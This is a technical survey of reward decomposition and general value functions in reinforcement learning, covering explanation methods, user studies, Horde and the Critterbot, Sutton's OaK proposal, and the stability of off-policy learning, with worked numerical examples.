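The robot prefers the short route because it is faster and saves battery, and it needs both reasons because of the higher collision risk. The explanation leaves out comfort. If two sets are equally small, the one with the larger sum is used. If one action is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both sets as empty.

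The result still depends on how the designer splits the reward. If the designer had merged speed and collisions into one "driving" component, the differences would be −1, +3 and +1, and the total preference would still be 3. But the positive set would be {3} and the negative set {−1}, so battery alone would explain the choice and the collision risk would look minor.

When Erwig and colleagues computed the MSX for all pairs of actions in the fruit game, one component was enough in the vast majority of cases. For moving right instead of left, an advantage of 0.14 from a single fruit outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. The explanations are therefore short, but Erwig and colleagues didn't test whether they helped people understand the agent.

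### What component values revealed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues used these tools to inspect their agents in Lunar Lander. They split its reward into eight components: crashing, landing safely, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel, and four shaping terms for angle, leg contact, distance and speed. The shaping terms drove nearly all the decisions of the drQ and drSARSA agents. Even close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the MSX consisted of the terms for speed and distance.

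If these terms had followed the potential-based formula exactly and the heads had converged, their differences would have been zero, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. The RDX is therefore a useful test of shaping that a designer believes is harmless, though a nonzero difference doesn't show whether the cause is a wrong formula or a head that hasn't converged.

The HRA agent preferred to do nothing even when that led to a crash. Its RDX showed that firing an engine incurred a fuel penalty and risked further penalties for speed and instability, all of which a quick crash avoided. The researchers also noticed large positive values for components that could only be negative, an error that other components could have hidden in a single total. They traced it to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting network weights, which produced small positive estimates early in training that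 bootstrapping then amplified.

### Component values as a debugging tool

MacGlashan and colleagues wanted a measure for continuous actions, where there is no short list of alternatives to compare. Their influence metric asks how much the direction in which the actor would adjust its action changes when one component is removed from the total:

Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. The difference between the two slopes is the slope of component i multiplied by its weight in the total. A head that has converged to −Φ(s) has the same value for every action in a given state, so its influence is zero however large that value is.

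In Lunar Lander, the shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, averaged over ten training runs. MacGlashan and colleagues thought the agent may have relied too heavily on shaping. This agrees with the earlier case study, although their agent used a different learning algorithm and continuous actions.

They then worked through three faults. In the first, the predicted value of landing stayed flat near the end of an episode, although the actual return didn't. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between. The researchers added an input for the time since the lander stopped moving, and the predictions improved markedly.

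The second fault was also a sign error, in which the predicted value of crashing sometimes rose above zero. Constraining that value to stay negative made the predictions easier to read but didn't make the agent fly any better.

The third concerned a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues cut the penalty's weight to 0.01, then gradually raised it to 1. Across ten runs, this significantly increased the robot's early forward progress.

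These cases show that component values can point to a specific fault, which a falling total score can't do. Nobody compared the method with ordinary debugging, so we don't know whether developers find faults faster this way. The standard agent also eventually learned both tasks without the fixes. MacGlashan and colleagues add that component values are the agent's estimates, which may be wrong.

### Do the explanations help other people?

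*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies that tested component values on people recruited online, one using a highway driving game and the other Ms. Pac-Man. Each study recruited 164 people. After the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly, 127 remained in the highway study and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as the reward for driving fast or the one for keeping to the right lane.

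The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. Half saw bar charts of the component values and half didn't. In each group, some saw scenes drawn at random from the agent's play, and the others saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks moments when the choice of action matters most.

| Comparison of correct answers | Highway | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Bars against no bars, random scenes | better, p = 0.014 | better, p < 0.001 |
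| Bars against no bars, HIGHLIGHTS scenes | better, p = 0.018 | better, p < 0.001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random scenes, no bars | no significant difference | better, p = 0.002 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. The bars helped in both games, but they didn't make every comparison easy. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants with bars and HIGHLIGHTS scenes judged it correctly 55% of the time, against 44% with bars and random scenes, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random scenes alone. The best groups, with or without bars, were correct only about 30% of the time for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred ghosts to pills. Participants with bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

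Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the method, because the bars show an agent's priorities almost directly. Predicting its next move or spotting a fault might be harder. People with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups. The Ms. Pac-Man charts covered only the chosen action, so people could not use them to compare actions. Neither study tested the MSX.

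Septon and colleagues also trained the agents with HRA, so the bars could show rewards that an agent would never collect. Participants could still rank the agents' priorities correctly, but the studies don't show that participants understood what the agents would do.

### Surveys and systems since 2025

Reward decomposition is now a standard tool in a small part of explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Ten of them explain an action by the rewards the agent expects, and eight of those use decomposition. Across the whole field, only 55 of the 238 papers that directly concern explanation include a user test.

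Some recent work uses the term differently. For instance, *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) splits a language model's training reward so that each part of a search system gets its own signal, with the aim of improving search results.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to reduce the labelling work. One model chooses an explanation tool for a user's plain-English question. If the question is about expected rewards, another model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return named components. The system then simulates the future and shows how much of each component the agent would receive at each step. In a test with four connected water tanks, it showed that the agent first corrected the level in one tank and then reduced the errors in both controlled tanks together.

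With the best model, the system chose the right kind of tool for about 97% of 90 test questions. That figure doesn't measure whether the components were well chosen. The numbers also come from a simulation run after training, so they may differ from the critic's own estimates.

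## General value functions and the Horde architecture

The component values described so far each predict part of the reward. The same learning methods can predict any signal the agent can measure, such as a light reading or the number of steps until a collision. General value functions (GVFs), which the Ms. Pac-Man agent used, make such predictions. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) proposed that a robot could store much of its knowledge about the world as a large collection of GVFs, all learned at the same time.

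### Four functions that define the question

A GVF answers a question about the future, which four question functions specify:

- The policy π is the behaviour that the prediction assumes.
- The signal r(s), which later papers call the cumulant, is the quantity to add up.
- The continuation function γ(s) lies between 0 and 1, and the sum stops on arrival in s with probability 1 − γ(s).
- The terminal payoff z(s) is an extra amount that counts only if the sum stops in s.

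If the sum stops at step T, the value of taking action a in state s and then following π is

q(s, a) = E[r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)]

The continuation function replaces the discount factor in the sum. In the corridor, let γ(s) be 0.9 everywhere except F, where the episode ends. From K, the agent is certain to get the shock and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the food before the sum stops. The expected total is −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, the ordinary value of K. An ordinary value function is therefore a GVF with the task reward as its signal and a terminal payoff of zero. If the signal is the food reward alone, the result is K's food value, 9.

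The agent carries on when the sum stops. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a race. The sum for one question could stop at the halfway point, while the runner's spouse might prefer a question whose sum stops when the runner comes home for dinner. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) points out that the definition requires only a process that moves from state to state, not actions or rewards.

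Here are two GVFs for the corridor that don't use the reward.

| | Steps until the agent is through the door | Probability of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | always step right | always step right |
| Signal | 1 on every step | 0 |
| Continuation | 0 on entering D, otherwise 1 | 0 on entering D, otherwise 1 |
| Terminal payoff | 0 | 1 in D |
| Answer in A | 2 | 1 |
| Answer in K | 1 | 1 |

The policy is part of the question, so the probability of a shock is 0 for a policy that always turns back in K, even if the agent always steps right.

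Because the question is exact, the correct answer is too, and Sutton and colleagues measure a learned GVF by how close it comes to that answer. How close it can come depends on what they call the answer functions: the features that describe each state and action, the policy the robot actually follows while learning, and a setting that controls how far back each error corrects earlier predictions. Two learners with the same question can settle on different answers if their features differ.

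### Many demons learning from one robot

Horde consists of many independent learners, called demons, each of which estimates one GVF. In the robot experiments, all demons in a run used the same features and learned from the same stream of behaviour, but each had its own weights.

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, and its actions rarely match a given demon's policy for more than a few steps in a row. A demon that needed complete runs of its own policy would learn very little. Horde therefore trains its demons off-policy with GQ(λ), an algorithm that can learn from these short stretches of matching actions.

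A prediction demon has a fixed policy, such as always driving forward, and learns to predict what would happen under that policy. A control demon's policy is to take the action it estimates to be best, so it learns how to maximise its signal. A prediction demon can also use a control demon's policy. For example, if a control demon has learned to follow walls, a prediction demon could predict the light reading at the end of a wall.

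Each control demon estimates values under its own best policy, as HRA's heads do. Unlike HRA, Horde doesn't add these estimates together, so they can all be correct at once, even though the robot can follow only one of the policies at a time.

### The Critterbot experiments

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot with three wheels and sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby objects. The first two experiments used one prediction demon each.

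One demon predicted how many time steps of about 30 milliseconds the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it kept driving forward. The robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting. The demon's signal was 1 on every step, and the sum stopped when the front infrared sensor passed a threshold. Its predictions closely matched the actual counts. Strictly, the demon predicted when the sensor reading would pass the threshold. Degris and Modayil (2012) note in *Scaling-Up Knowledge for a Cognizant Robot* that this reading also depends on the wall's colour and material.

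The other demon predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. It learned the stopping time on carpet, then adapted when the researchers held the robot in the air and again when they put it on a wooden floor.

The third experiment tested learning in parallel. The robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random, with a bias towards repeating its last action, while eight control demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor, including four proximity sensors, a magnetometer and a wheel-speed sensor. After 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours, all eight policies were close to optimal. In separate runs, a single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps to perform similarly well.

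Learning the eight policies one after another would therefore have taken about 200,000 steps, twice as many as learning them in parallel. Each demon needed four times as much experience as it would have alone, because most of that experience came from random movements. The advantage of parallel learning should grow with the number of demons. Sutton and colleagues suggested that thousands or millions more could have learned from the same data, but this experiment had only eight.

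In the last experiment, the robot moved around a pen for 61,200 steps, about 8.5 hours, choosing at random among 27 combinations of wheel speeds. A control demon then learned from the recording how to maximise the reading of the front light sensor. When the researchers placed the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, it typically turned at once and drove towards the light. Over seven pairs of test runs, its light readings were much higher than those from random movement.

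Degris and Modayil later ran 20 prediction demons on the same robot. Each predicted a sensor or motor reading after the robot repeated one action for an average of between 10 milliseconds and one second. Errors fell substantially in the first half hour. Without any individual tuning, every demon eventually did better than the best constant prediction, though that is an easy baseline to beat.

### Exact questions about signals nobody wants

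A GVF's signal, policy and stopping rule define what its number means, but they don't show whether the agent has any reason to want the signal. The demon that maximised the magnetometer reading learned which way the robot should face, although a high reading was of no use to the robot. The Critterbot had no main task. Sutton's NeurIPS talk *Learning About Sensorimotor Data* reported thousands of predictions learned ten times a second on a physical robot, and described them as "non-reward predictions".

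To explain why a state is worth reaching, we have to connect the prediction to the reward. For the shock question in the corridor, we first discount the future as the critic does, by having the sum also stop with probability 0.1 on entering K. The predictions are then 0.9 in A, 1 in K and 0 in D. We then multiply them by the shock's reward of −2, which gives −1.8, −2 and 0, the shock values from the first section. HRA's Ms. Pac-Man agent used weights in the same way to turn predictions about locations into values. The GVF for steps until the door has no such weight, because the corridor's reward doesn't depend on the number of steps.

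The origin of a value can also be obscured when one demon uses another's prediction. Sutton and colleagues suggest that one demon could learn the concept "near an obstacle" as the probability of a bump within a few seconds of random movement. A second demon could then predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall, using the first demon's prediction as its terminal payoff.

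Suppose one demon in the corridor predicts the total reward, and its prediction in K is 7. A second demon has a signal of 0, and its sum stops on entering K, where it receives the first demon's prediction as its terminal payoff. The second demon's prediction in A is then also 7, with no record of the food or the shock. An ordinary critic loses the same information when it bootstraps.

Unlike a single critic, Horde keeps a reference from the second demon's question to the first demon, which an engineer can follow to find that the 7 is a prediction of total reward. To recover the 9 and the −2, the engineer would need separate demons for food and shock, each with its own second demon.

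Errors pass along the same chain. If the first demon wrongly estimated K at 12, the correct answer to the second demon's question would also be 12. The second demon could then have zero error by Horde's measure, even though the agent will collect only 7 from K.

### Choosing the questions

The researchers wrote the Critterbot's questions by hand. A simple alternative is to predict every sensor reading at several time scales, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* calls nexting. Engineers have also chosen GVFs for bionic limbs, laser welding, robot reflexes and a system that stimulates the spinal cords of cats to make them walk (Kearney, Günther and colleagues, 2021, *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*).

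An agent can also learn which questions to use. Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, did this with two neural networks. The question network produces the signals and, in some experiments, their discount factors. The answer network learns to predict them and also contains the agent's policy and ordinary value function. Training repeats two steps:

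1. The answer network makes several updates, on both the main task and the current questions.
2. The question network changes its questions in whatever direction would have made those updates more useful for the main task.

The second step uses a meta-gradient, a derivative taken through the learning process itself. The GVFs always assume the agent's current policy.

In the strictest test, only the discovered questions trained the layers that represent the state, while the main task trained just the final layer, which used that representation. The agents still learned optimal policies in two small navigation tasks and did about as well as a strong standard agent on Atari games. Under the same restriction, hand-written questions about rewards or changes in pixels led to almost no learning on the Atari games. But training through the discovered questions was slower than training directly on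 the main task. Two questions were too few in one of the navigation tasks, and 128 slowed learning.

Veeriah and colleagues selected questions for their effect on training, so the questions don't have to mean anything to a person. The agent also doesn't need the answers to choose its actions. A developer could discard the questions and answers after training, as developers often do with critics.

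In Kearney and colleagues' method, the controller takes the GVFs' predictions as inputs. They tested it in Monsoon World, where an agent tends a field but can't observe the season. Watering the field gives a reward of 1 in a drought and 0 in a monsoon, and not watering gives the reverse. An agent that saw only the outcomes of its actions did no better than chance. It acted almost optimally when given two expert-written GVFs that predicted when watering would next succeed or fail, and about as well with two GVFs it had discovered itself. But Monsoon World has only four states, and the method was sensitive to its step sizes.

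*Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (Nath, Subbaraj et al., 2023) made discovered GVF questions easier to interpret. Its system divides an image into objects and creates one signal for each. In a grid with coloured goals, the GVFs for the red and blue goals were each highest near their own goal. This shows which object a prediction is about, but not how much of the agent's value comes from that object, because the signals aren't shares of the reward and the predictions don't add up to the main value. The method also struggles to separate objects with similar colours, and hand-written GVFs still made the best inputs for the controller.

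### Subtasks in Sutton's OaK proposal

GVFs also underlie part of OaK ("options and knowledge"), Sutton's proposed design for an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. An option, such as "walk to the door", is a policy together with a rule for when to stop following it. Sutton's NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture* describes five steps that the agent repeats: it constructs a feature of the state, sets itself a subtask based on that feature, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model.

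Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) described the last four steps earlier, in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They write each subtask as a GVF with a fixed signal and terminal payoff, and the agent searches for the best policy and stopping rule. The signal is the ordinary task reward. The terminal payoff is the main critic's estimate for the state where the option stops, plus a bonus if the chosen feature is high there.

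This method's critic is a weighted sum of features, and the method computes the bonus by replacing the chosen feature's weight with one of the highest values that weight has had. Suppose each corridor cell has its own feature, so the weight for K equals K's value, 7. If the food reward varies and K's weight was once 9, stopping in K is worth 9 in K's subtask instead of 7. The agent can then learn in advance how to reach K for times when K is more valuable. Without the bonus, the subtask would mostly repeat the main task.

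This subtask shows that the agent is heading for K and that K was once worth 9. It doesn't show which reward made K worth 9, because the payoff comes from the main critic as a single number. OaK's subtasks can therefore have the same gap as a chain of Horde demons, even though every subtask has reward built in.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues include the task reward in their subtasks because an option that ignores it may be useless for planning. In their example, two rooms are joined by a hallway, and the shortest path to the hallway crosses an area where each step loses 1 point. A subtask that rewards only speed leads through this area, while a reward-respecting one leads around it. With exact option models, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster than using single actions alone, and adding the shortest-path option made it slower.

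*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns options from rewards based on its own representation of the game, and the task reward affects only the main network that chooses among them. The paper argues that when rewards are rare, a method that depends on them has nothing to learn from at first. Wayfarer can learn useful behaviour before it finds any informative reward, but the signal that trains an option does not indicate whether that option earns task reward.

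OaK is still a proposal. Sutton said in a May 2026 lecture at MIT that he couldn't show large-scale examples, mainly because neural networks still can't reliably keep learning without forgetting or losing the ability to learn, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He has since left Keen Technologies with his colleague Khurram Javed to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they said they aim to build a continually learning system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

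## Stability and cost of learning many value functions at once

How hard it is to learn many value functions at once depends mostly on whether they share a policy. In the corridor, the food and shock heads both estimate value under a policy of always stepping right, so every step right trains both. Horde's demons can each estimate value under a different policy, although the robot follows only one. They need much more data, and their estimates can grow without limit even when all the rewards are small.

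### Thousands of predictions about one policy

Modayil, White and colleagues, in *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, measured the case that takes little computation, using a robot that followed the walls of a small pen. It learned 2,160 predictions about its own sensors and features, at time scales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. All the predictions were about what would happen if the robot kept following the walls, so it could use TD(λ), a standard form of TD learning in which λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back each error corrects earlier estimates.

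A full cycle took 55 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the 100 milliseconds between the robot's actions. The computation grows in proportion to the number of predictions times the number of features. After 3 hours and 20 minutes, every prediction had a lower error than the best constant guess, with no individual tuning.

But these predictions only cover what happens if the robot keeps following the walls. A demon that predicts the result of turning left has to be defined for a different policy.

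### Importance ratios and their variance

The robot could follow each demon's policy in turn, but with a thousand policies each would get 0.1% of the time. Off-policy learning instead lets every demon learn from whatever the robot does. To correct for the mismatch, a demon weights what it observes by the importance ratio

ρ = π(a|s) / b(a|s)

where π is the demon's target policy and b is the behaviour policy, which chooses the robot's actions.

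Suppose the behaviour policy picks among three actions with equal probability, and the target policy always picks the same one. The ratio is 3 when the two agree and 0 when they don't, which averages to 1. The ratios multiply over a sequence of actions. The robot matches the target policy for five steps in a row once in 243 tries, and the weight is then 243. If the matching sequence has a return of 7, the learner records 1,701 once in 243 tries and 0 otherwise. The average is 7, which is correct, but the weight has a variance of 242, and each extra step roughly triples that variance.

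Bootstrapping avoids these long products. A one-step TD update needs only one ratio, because the next state's estimate replaces everything that follows. Methods that also correct earlier states bring some of the products back. With γ = λ = 0.9, each matching step multiplies the weight of earlier states by 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so a state five steps back has a weight of about 85. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these weights can grow without bound.

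### How off-policy estimates diverge

One-step updates have a different problem. Their estimates can diverge when a learner combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, in which states share weights instead of each having its own table entry. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) gives a minimal example of divergence. A critic with a single weight θ estimates the value of one state as θ and the value of the next as 2θ. The reward between them is 0, and the discount factor is close to 1. If θ is 10, the first state's target is about 20, so an update with a step size of 0.1 raises θ to about 11. This also raises the second state's value to about 22, so the next update raises θ to about 12.1. If the critic keeps learning from this transition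 alone, θ grows forever. An agent that follows the target policy must also leave the second state, and the update there stops the growth.

The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the food head estimates θ in K and 2θ in D, while A has its own weight. The exact food values are 9 and 10, so no θ fits both. The head assumes that the agent always steps right, but the actual agent steps right in K only with probability b and otherwise turns back to A. Importance ratios correct for its choice of action in K, but they don't change how rarely it reaches D. For each visit to K, the average update to θ, before multiplying by the step size, is

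0.8θ + b(20 − 4θ)

The first term is K's TD error, 0.9 × 2θ − θ. The second is 2b times D's TD error, 10 − 2θ. The factor of 2 appears because D's estimate is 2θ.

| Probability b of stepping right in K | Food value of K | Food value of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.33 | 16.67 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1 | no limit | no limit |

The estimates get worse as visits to D become rarer, and at b = 0.2 or below they diverge.

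Learning can move away from the true values even when the model can represent them exactly. In an example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), all rewards are 0, so θ = 0 gives the exact values. When 99% of the updates come from the first state, θ still moves away from 0 unless it starts there.

TD learning with neural networks can diverge even without off-policy data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) points out. So *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is too simple for neural networks when it states that any two parts of the triad are safe together. Combining all three parts doesn't always cause divergence, either. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that ordinary off-policy TD converges in some processes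 whose statistics look the same forward and backward.

The reward does not affect whether a linear critic diverges. Raising the food reward from 10 to 100 would change the constant in the corridor formula from 20b to 200b, but the multiplier on θ would still be 0.8 − 4b. In the general analysis by Sutton and colleagues, the reward also appears only in the constant term. If a linear critic is stable for the total reward, we can therefore add separate heads for food and shock without risking divergence, provided they use the same features, policy, discount factor and training data. A head with a different policy has its own multiplier and can diverge while the others remain stable.

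### GQ(λ) line by line

GQ(λ), which trains Horde's demons, is designed to remain stable with all three parts of the triad. Each demon stores three lists with one number per feature: the main weights θ, a second set of weights w, and a trace e, which is a fading record of recent features. Let φ be the features of the current state and action. A dot between two lists means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the demon's prediction is θ·φ. On each step, Sutton and colleagues compute the following in their Horde paper:

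1. e ← φ + γλρe. The old trace fades, and the current features join it. If the target policy would never take the current action, ρ is 0 and the old trace disappears.
2. φ̄ = Σₐ π(a|s′)φ(s′, a). This averages the next state's features over the actions of the target policy.
3. δ = r + (1 − γ)z + γθ·φ̄ − θ·φ. This is the TD error for a general value function with signal r and terminal payoff z.
4. θ ← θ + α₁[δe − γ(1 − λ)(w·e)φ̄]. The first part is the ordinary TD update, and the second part corrects it.
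5. w ← w + α₂[δe − (w·φ)φ]. The second weights learn to predict the TD error from the features.

Here γ is the continuation function, evaluated at the current state in line 1 and at the next state in lines 3 and 4. The step sizes are α₁ and α₂.

The correction is needed because changing θ also changes the target. In the example with values θ and 2θ, the TD error at θ = 10 is about 10. Once w has learned to predict that error, the correction with λ = 0 is 10 × 2 = 20, since the next state's feature is 2. The total is 10 − 20 = −10, so θ falls from 10 to 9 instead of rising to 11. It then continues towards 0, where the TD error vanishes. This works only if w's prediction stays accurate as θ changes. Since w starts at 0, the first updates are close to ordinary TD.

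Every line takes time proportional to the number of features. The wall-following robot uses 6,065 features, so the three lists together hold about 18,000 numbers per demon. Least-squares TD is also fairly robust to off-policy data, but it uses a table with an entry for every pair of features, which would be almost 37 million entries for this robot.

TDC is a close relative of GQ(λ). Earlier convergence proofs for TDC with eligibility traces covered only versions that project the weights back into a fixed region. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* proves convergence without this projection.

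### Stable methods can still give wrong values

GQ(λ) belongs to the gradient-TD family, whose linear versions converge to the solution ordinary TD would reach if it were stable. That solution can be poor. In the corridor with b = 0.1, the average TD update is 2 + 0.4θ, which is 0 at θ = −5, so a gradient-TD critic with λ = 0 would converge to food values of −5 in K and −10 in D, even though the food reward is positive.

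| Method, with b = 0.1 | Food value of K | Food value of D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 9 | 10 |
| Ordinary TD | no limit | no limit |
| Gradient TD | −5 | −10 |
| Emphatic TD | 6.33 | 12.66 |
| Target network | no limit | no limit |
| Target network with a penalty of θ² | 3.33 | 6.67 |

Emphatic TD, which Sutton, Mahmood and White introduced, weights each update by the emphasis of the state being updated. In its simplest form, a state's emphasis is 1 plus γρ times the emphasis of the previous state, where ρ is the ratio for the action that led from one to the other. In the corridor, K has an emphasis of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Stepping right from K has a ratio of 10, so D has an emphasis of 1 + 0.9 × 10 × 1.9 = 18.1. The larger emphasis compensates for the rare visits to D and brings the values close to those of an agent that always steps right.

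Emphatic TD needs only one set of weights and one step size, and *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) shows that it is sound for off-policy learning. But the emphasis multiplies importance sampling ratios from step to step, so it can vary widely. Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard driving task, in *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2017). It reached a lower final error than ordinary TD but learned significantly more slowly from off-policy data.

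Most deep reinforcement learning instead takes its bootstrapped estimates from a target network, a copy of the critic that stays fixed between periodic updates. If the food head trains to completion between updates, each new weight is (1.8 × old weight + 2) / 1.4. Starting from 0, the weight becomes 1.43, 3.27, 5.63 and so on. Updating the copy more or less often would change only how fast the weight diverges.

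*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that a well-tuned update frequency can guarantee convergence, even for neural networks with off-policy data, but this example must violate the proof's conditions. For linear critics, *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) proves convergence when a penalty on large weights is added. The penalty also changes the solution, as the last row of the table shows.

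### A thousand policies on one robot

*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) tested gradient TD on a robot with 53 sensors. The robot learned 795 predictions, one for each combination of a sensor, one of three time scales and one of five policies, such as always driving forward. It chose a random action half the time and otherwise repeated its last one. Each cycle took 45 milliseconds on a laptop, so computation wasn't the bottleneck. But each step matched only one of the five policies and so updated only 159 predictions, whereas the wall-following robot could update all of its predictions on every step.

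The researchers checked the predictions' accuracy by interrupting learning about every five seconds to follow one of the policies for five seconds. These tests took up half of the 7.3-hour run. On average, the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in the actual returns. None diverged in this run, but some had diverged in earlier runs with a larger step size for θ or a smaller one for w.

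Testing every policy in this way would be impractical with a thousand of them. White and colleagues therefore estimated the projected Bellman error, the part of the average TD error that the features could still correct. In the one-step case it equals

E[δφ] · (E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[δφ])

where each average takes the importance ratios into account. The expression in parentheses is expensive to compute directly, but the second weights w already approximate it. The robot only had to keep a running average of δ(e·w), one number per prediction.

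To check this measure, White and colleagues ran the robot again with 265 predictions and reset the predictions' main weights to zero partway through. The estimated error followed a curve similar to that of the error from the tests. They then ran 1,000 predictions, each with its own randomly generated policy, for seven hours, and the average estimated error fell. Each cycle took 85 milliseconds on a four-core desktop computer.

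This shows that the robot could learn about a thousand policies in real time, but not that all the predictions were accurate. The projected Bellman error can be zero even when the values are wrong. In the corridor, it is zero at θ = −5, where the critic gives the food a negative value. Only a test that follows the policy, or a comparison with a known exact answer, would reveal the mistake.

### Choosing actions that help many predictions

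White's robot moved at random, but a robot can also choose actions that are informative for its predictions. Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024), in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, do this with GVFExplorer. It estimates Mᵢ(s, a), the variance of the return for GVF i, and sets the probability of each action in proportion to

√(Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s)² Mᵢ(s, a))

Suppose one GVF's policy always takes the food path at the fork and another's always takes the water path. If the food return has a variance of 16 and the water return a variance of 1, the standard deviations are 4 and 1, so the agent takes the food path 80% of the time. After 100 visits, the variances of the two estimated averages add up to 16/80 + 1/20 = 0.25. Splitting the visits equally would give 16/50 + 1/50 = 0.34.

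In a 20 × 20 grid with 40 GVFs, one for each pairing of four policies and ten signals, GVFExplorer had a lower average error than acting randomly or following each policy in turn. It also reduced errors faster in two simulated robot tasks, though these used only two GVFs each and five runs.

Choosing better actions can't remove the conflict between policies. Jain and colleagues prove that the variance of their off-policy estimate is finite if the average squared ratio in every state is below 1/γ². To meet this condition at γ = 0.9, a behaviour policy must pick a deterministic policy's action more than 81% of the time in every state. It can't do that for two policies that pick different actions in the same state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers limit the ratios in practice.

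GVFExplorer also needs a second network to estimate the variances. Jain and colleagues did not test it on signals with very different ranges, and they warn that it might collect too much data for the signals with the largest numbers.

### Recent results with deep networks

Elelimy, Daley and colleagues extended multi-step gradient TD to neural networks. A second network replaces w and predicts the TD error. In their best version, a penalty keeps this network's weights small, which brings the method closer to ordinary TD. They used it to train PPO's critic, and the agent outperformed standard PPO in two of four simulated robot tasks, performed similarly in the other two, and ran at the same speed. A related method beat two ordinary TD methods in all five games of MinAtar, a simplified set of Atari games. Elelimy and colleagues avoided importance ratios because of their variance. Their best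 version had no convergence proof for neural networks.

A later result suggests that much of this advantage came from how the algorithms chose their step sizes. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each network weight, based on how strongly the value estimate depends on that weight. Unlike Adam, it doesn't use the TD error, so it can include the step size in the trace without information about future errors. With this optimiser, an ordinary TD critic matched or beat a gradient-TD critic on all seven robot tasks. The two critics also performed similarly on MinAtar.

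For a single critic, the second network may therefore not be worth using. But each agent in these tests learned one main value function, for a policy close to its own behaviour, so the results don't show that ordinary TD would be stable for hundreds of heads with different policies.

Another option is to replace the separate heads with one critic that takes the policy as an input. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, develop such a critic for an actor whose policy keeps changing. They prove convergence for a linear version that learns off-policy from fixed targets. The behaviour policy only has to cover the feature combinations that matter for the target policy, not every state and action. However, the proof assumes that one set of weights can represent the values of every policy under consideration.

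### Shared layers and unequal scales

Horde's demons have separate weights on top of fixed features, so training one doesn't change another's prediction unless they are linked. In a neural network with several heads on shared layers, training one head can change another's prediction. Suppose the shared layers produce the number 1 in K, which the food head multiplies by 8 and the shock head by −2. The food estimate of 8 should be 9, while the shock estimate of −2 is correct. A training step of size 0.01 on the food error raises the shared number by 0.01 × 1 × 8 = 0.08. The food estimate improves to 8.64, but the shock estimate changes to −2.16.

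The shock head now pulls the shared number back, but only weakly. Each head's pull is its error times its multiplier, which is 0.36 × 8 = 2.88 for food and 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 for shock. In this small example the heads could adjust their multipliers instead, and a larger network could use different shared features for food and shock.

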